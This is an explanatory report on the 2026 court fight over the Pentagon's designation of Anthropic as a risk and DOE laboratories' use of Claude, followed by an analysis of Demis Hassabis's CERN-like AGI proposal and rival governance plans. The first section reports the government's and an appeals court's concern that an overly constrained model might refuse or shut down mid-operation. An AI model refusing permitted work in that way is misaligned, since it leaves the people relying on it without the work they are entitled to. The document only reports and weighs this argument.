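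The two sides disagree most sharply over what a refusal proves. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can cancel the contract and buy from someone else, and the Pentagon had three other suppliers. To justify a designation, the government needed to show that having Claude in its systems was dangerous. The worry about interrupted operations is a serious argument where soldiers depend on the model, but a much weaker one at a laboratory where a scientist uses Claude to write code, since a refusal there would delay the work by an afternoon at most.

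### Two rulings on two statutes

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin first issued a preliminary injunction, which paused the phase-out while the case went on. On 27 August 2026 she ruled for Anthropic, striking down the designation made under a law that protects the defence industrial base and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. She doubted that the government's security concerns were sincere, partly because it was using Anthropic's Mythos model itself. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) noted reports that the model was being used by the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon.

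On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail, and the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The decision concerned Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors operate for it, and did not order DOE to remove anything. A laboratory that does work for the Pentagon may still have to keep Claude out of those projects.

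Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What happened at the laboratories

DOE kept using Claude through the dispute. In July its chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, told FedScoop that "everybody wants it" (*Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*). She said DOE had been "grandfathered in" because it bought Claude in 2024, so it had "some time to keep working with it". She also said DOE would wait for the courts. Without the injunction, the six months would have run out at the end of August.

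The evidence for particular laboratories is thinner.

| Use of Claude | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's own Joulix software, for drafting and searching | In use | Continued, by Zimmer's account in July |
| Coding pilots at Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest | In DOE's inventory of AI uses | FedScoop described them as current in July |
| General access for Livermore's staff | Available to about 10,000 people | No public confirmation that it continued or stopped |
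| Lawrence Berkeley | In use | No public information |
| The nuclear classifier | Running on Claude's traffic | Anthropic's to run; the state of the NNSA's testing is unknown |
| Projects under the December partnership | Proposed | No result announced; Anthropic pledged resources in October |

The inventory is weak evidence that the pilots were still active. The disclosures that FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* examined in March covered 2025, before the dispute. Such inventories also leave out most research and national security uses, which matter most at a weapons laboratory. DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions in March about its phase-out plans, and the outcome of its contract review is not public. No laboratory is known to have shut Claude off.

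The Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude within days, and the health department disabled it temporarily. DOE responded more slowly and had not dismantled anything when the injunction arrived, so its response turned out to be less disruptive, though DOE could not have known that in March.

### Reliance on one vendor

Zimmer's department responded to the episode by adding suppliers. Joulix already offered Google's Gemini, and by July DOE was working to add OpenAI's models. Zimmer turned down Grok and Perplexity because few employees had asked for them.

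The protection a second supplier gives depends on the work. About 100 Treasury engineers who had used Claude for coding moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and a spokesman said the change had "proceeded easily". The State Department had built its chatbot on several models and could remove one. NASA had two chatbots based on Claude and no obvious replacement model for either. Replacing Claude in the tools that Anthropic offered DOE in December would probably be harder than at Treasury or State but easier than at NASA. Other companies' models can use Model Context Protocol servers, and much of a Skill consists of ordinary written instructions, so a laboratory could move both to another model. However, it would have to test every step again and would lose the engineers who built them.

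Installing Anthropic's models on the laboratories' own computers, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI's o3, would not have helped in this dispute. A local copy protects a laboratory if the supplier raises its prices, withdraws a product or goes out of business. But Anthropic never threatened to cut off the laboratories, and a presidential order to stop using a company's technology applies to local copies too.

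Anthropic itself was more exposed. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and the GSA closed Anthropic's main route to civilian agencies on the same day as Trump's order. In June, the Commerce Department issued a separate order, prompted by a security flaw, that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had to withdraw them from all users for more than two weeks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, posted that the company was still a designated risk. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, told FedScoop that these mixed signals could scare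 off other customers, who might fear becoming the administration's next target.

By the autumn, civilian agencies were welcoming Anthropic again. On 8 October it was among the companies that pledged resources to the Genesis Mission, and on 27 October it signed a new agreement with the GSA. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal*, reported that the agreement also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments and cited an estimate that it will save the government $1 billion. If all of the saving comes from the 40% discount, the buyers would still pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. Anthropic may have made its pledge partly to regain favour, but OpenAI and Google, which had not lost favour, made pledges on the same day.

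The new terms are worse for the agencies than the old ones, which offered Claude for $1 a year. They also don't guarantee access. The GSA cancelled the first agreement within hours of a presidential post, and the appeals court's ruling leaves the Pentagon's designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing.

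## What does Demis Hassabis mean by a CERN-like final stage for AGI?

Demis Hassabis wants scientists from many countries to finish building artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, in a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He has described the centre briefly in interviews and talks, and has said little about its membership, funding or powers.

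### AI as a tool for science

DeepMind's first business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, by which Hassabis mainly meant science and medicine. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, covers how Hassabis chooses problems. He looks for a space of possible answers too large to search one by one, enough data or a good enough simulator for a program to learn the shape of that space, and a clear measure of success.

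Protein folding met all three conditions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over several decades, and DeepMind trained its AlphaFold program on them. AlphaFold learned which shapes were plausible and could then predict a new protein's shape in seconds. DeepMind used it to predict some 200 million structures and published them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold.

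AlphaFold relied on public science for both its training data and its distribution. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, which McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said the public data was one reason for releasing the protein structures free. He also thought that DeepMind alone could only "scratch the surface" of what biologists would do with them. But the decision was Google's, and Hassabis doubted that every company would have made it. Isomorphic Labs, the commercial drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

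Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His favourite proposed test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *Daedalus* he expected AI to remain a tool for about a decade, with human experts supplying the hypotheses. By October he had shortened that timetable. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away and that he hoped to work on fundamental physics with his AGI system and some great human scientists.

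### What Google DeepMind supplies to governments

The science tools that Google DeepMind promised the US laboratories in December 2025 are mostly specialised. The first was its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. Google planned to add AlphaEvolve, which writes and improves algorithms; AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA; and WeatherNext, a weather model.

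The same month, the company signed a memorandum with the British government, promising British scientists priority access to its science tools. It also planned to open an automated laboratory in the UK in 2026, where robots would make and test new materials, including possible superconductors. Scientists in both countries can use the models, but Google controls them and decides what to build next, whereas the CERN proposal would require it to share that control.

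### The proposal, from 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 Hassabis described three institutions that would work alongside one another. The only one that would build anything was a "CERN for AGI", where researchers from many countries would do the most advanced work together and make it as safe as possible. An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. A "technical UN" would give many governments a say in how the world uses the systems.

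Hassabis had no method for getting governments to join such bodies. At a Paris summit in February 2025, where the US and Britain refused to sign the final statement, he told Axios that AI rules had to be international and that agreement seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He made the same point in London that June, according to AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025).

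Hassabis gave his best-known version of the idea at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. He said it had always been his dream that, as AGI came close, the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". Philosophers, social scientists and economists would join the technologists in working out what people want from AGI. But he said "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

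At Stanford four months later, Hassabis said he would have taken this approach "if I could have waved a magic wand". He thought it would have delayed AGI by perhaps ten years, but people would have benefited in the meantime from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which researchers would have split off from the main work. He blamed chatbots for closing off this route. Language models turned out to be a product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and this started a race.

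| Question | What Hassabis has said | What he has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who would take part? | The best minds in the world, with people from outside technology | Whether the members would be states, companies or individuals |
| Which work would they share? | The final steps to AGI | Where those steps begin |
| What would happen to commercial work? | Specialised tools would carry on | The future of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude |
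| Who would be in charge? | Many countries should have a say in how AGI is used | Funding, voting and ownership of the finished system |

The most awkward gap in the proposal concerns commercial work. A general-purpose model is harder to separate from AGI research than a protein-folding program is. Hassabis says that foundation models, which include Gemini, will form the backbone of any future AGI. A joint project would therefore need the companies' main products, which they would want to keep selling and improving during the project.

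The "final steps" are also vague, though the *Daedalus* conversation gives some idea of them. Hassabis thought then that AI still lacked true creativity, consistency and the ability to keep learning. He also thought AGI might require a few more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A joint centre could plausibly do that research and test what it produced.

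### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954, and it now has 25 members. They pay for it roughly in proportion to national income, contributing over a billion Swiss francs a year in total. Each member has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, usually a government official and a scientist. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while thousands of visiting physicists design the experiments and analyse the results. Most of these physicists work for universities and other institutes.

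Under CERN's founding treaty, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. The United States has never been a member, although the Department of Energy helped pay for CERN's largest accelerator. A CERN for AGI without the United States would exclude most of the leading AI companies.

### Where the comparison fails

CERN can publish everything because discoveries like the Higgs boson have no direct commercial or military use. AGI would be very valuable to companies and armies, and both could use the methods if a centre published them. Hassabis raised this danger in Paris, when he asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from repurposing general-purpose technology that others had released openly. A CERN for AGI would probably have to give up CERN's rule on publication and much of the openness that makes the comparison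 attractive.

The physicists who founded CERN also needed one another more than AI companies do. No European country could easily afford the accelerators alone, so each gained from joining. In AI, a handful of companies already own the models and employ the people who know how to train them. These companies would give up a lead by joining, so governments would have to compel them or offer them something in return.

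Somebody would also have to decide when the final stage begins. In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he expected AGI around 2030 and possibly in 2029. By October his forecast was two to three years, which allowed for 2028. In September his co-founder Shane Legg still thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived, which suggests that some people already thought it had. Companies have reason to disagree about the starting point, since the leader would benefit from a later start and companies behind it from an earlier one.

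Speed is another problem. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949. CERN's founding treaty took effect in 1954, and the laboratory's first accelerator ran in 1957. If Hassabis's October forecast is right, an AGI centre on the same timetable would open several years too late.

Some of these objections have reasonable answers, though none of the answers explains why the company or country in the lead would give up its position. Hassabis asked for a CERN "equivalent", so the centre could adopt CERN's joint research and shared ownership without its open publication. AGI's commercial and military value also gives states a reason to join, because a share in a joint project insures them against losing the race. The final stage could start when AI systems reach test scores agreed in advance.

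### Two more detailed designs

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed plan for a European centre in January 2025. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or roughly ten times CERN's annual budget each year. The three-year total is still less than half of the $80 billion that Microsoft said it would spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

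Although the plan's title refers to CERN, its research structure follows ARPA, the US defence research agency, whose programme directors have wide freedom to choose and fund outside teams. In-house teams would do the work that needs more security or closer collaboration. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two expert boards would check that the research served the centre's mission and advise on scaling and deployment. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The centre could license its technology and rent out computing power.

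This design fills most of the gaps Hassabis left, but it serves a different purpose. Petropoulos and colleagues want Europe to catch up economically and to build AI that people can trust. Neither the United States nor China would be a founder, and nothing in the plan requires American or Chinese companies to stop their own work. The centre might do valuable safety research, but it would also compete with those companies.

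*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) addresses the race directly by proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else, share the benefits fairly and keep the site highly secure. Companies could still build narrow systems, which fits Hassabis's idea of splitting off tools like AlphaFold.

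MAGIC is closer than the European plan to what Hassabis described, and it shows how much he left out. If companies may keep working outside the centre, the race continues. Otherwise, the project depends on a worldwide ban and inspectors who can find violations. The MAGIC paper explicitly leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible. A single legal developer would also hold enormous power, and its members would have to trust whoever controlled the site.

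### The American plan of July 2026

Hassabis eventually published a plan for something much smaller than a CERN-like project. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, his July 2026 essay, proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. The essay does not mention CERN.

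At first, companies would volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could sell it in the United States. The national laboratories would help with national security tests, as the National Nuclear Security Administration had already done with Claude. In a serious emergency, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

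The American body most resembles the inspectorate among the three institutions Hassabis described in 2025, but it would begin in one country. The companies would still build AGI separately and own what they built. Hassabis hoped the body would lead to shared international standards. Barbara Kellerman, who writes about leadership, concluded in *AI – Who Must Lead?* that he thought it better to start in one country than not to start at all.

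The smaller plan quickly won support, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thought it better than direct government regulation. Kahn also reports objections. FINRA's critics say it goes easy on the brokers who pay for it, and an AI body could do the same. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. The plan would also miss models that a government builds for its own armed forces, since nobody needs permission to sell them.

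### The change of role

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after the essay, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In his message to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), he said he felt AGI was "close at hand". Gruber (2026) quotes him as wanting "time and space to focus on the big picture".

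Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that, at the time of the change, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and several senior researchers had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and had gone to Anthropic. Hassabis now has more time to campaign for a joint project but less direct authority over the models that Google would have to contribute to it.

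In September Hassabis became a director of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's essays do not represent Google's official view. Hassabis is not known to have returned to the CERN proposal since May. In his October interview he argued that bad regulation is worse than none, a view more consistent with the flexible body he proposed in July than with a treaty organisation.

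### Does the promise cost anything?

Robert Wright objected in January that supporting a pause if everyone else agrees is "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects everyone else to agree. Hassabis can get credit for restraint while Google keeps competing. He reacted to the launch of ChatGPT with "This is war", according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026).

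In his defence, Hassabis argues that stopping alone would achieve little. At Stanford he compared the situation to a prisoners' dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if nobody rushed, but each gains by rushing whatever the others do. A company in that position would have no reason to keep a promise to stop. His answer at Davos, however, implies that he would prefer to stop if the others did. If so, the companies mainly need assurance about one another's intentions, and frank talks with some checking might be enough. If Google would instead be tempted to cheat, only inspection and penalties would work. The CERN proposal therefore depends heavily on the inspectorate that Hassabis once proposed alongside it.

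Hassabis's work on the July plan counts in his favour. He spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and compulsory tests could delay Google's own models. But Google was already behind schedule that summer, so a coordinated slowdown would have hurt it less than the leading companies. Wright's criticism of the CERN proposal still holds. Hassabis could answer it on his own by naming the test results that should start the final stage and saying what Google would contribute if its rivals did the same.

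### Altman and Amodei

OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closest to a written promise of this kind. It says OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. The charter suggests that this could apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, so it could easily avoid having to keep the promise.

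Altman has also proposed something like Hassabis's centre. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that leading governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that companies could agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year. By 2026 he had turned to the second approach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to agree on successive limits and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

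Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put more emphasis than Hassabis on which countries lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead, deny rivals advanced chips and later share the benefits with countries that cooperate. Hassabis, by contrast, says that agreement within the West would not be enough.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk soon agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Hassabis said the details needed work but the "direction is correct", Hindustan Times reported in *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In November Amodei asked for a law that would let the US government block risky training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general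 pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman now agree that AI companies need outside checks and some way to slow down together. Amodei would give the government the power to block a model. Hassabis would begin with an industry-funded body, and Altman with limits that companies agree on among themselves. Under all three plans, each company would still build its own AGI.
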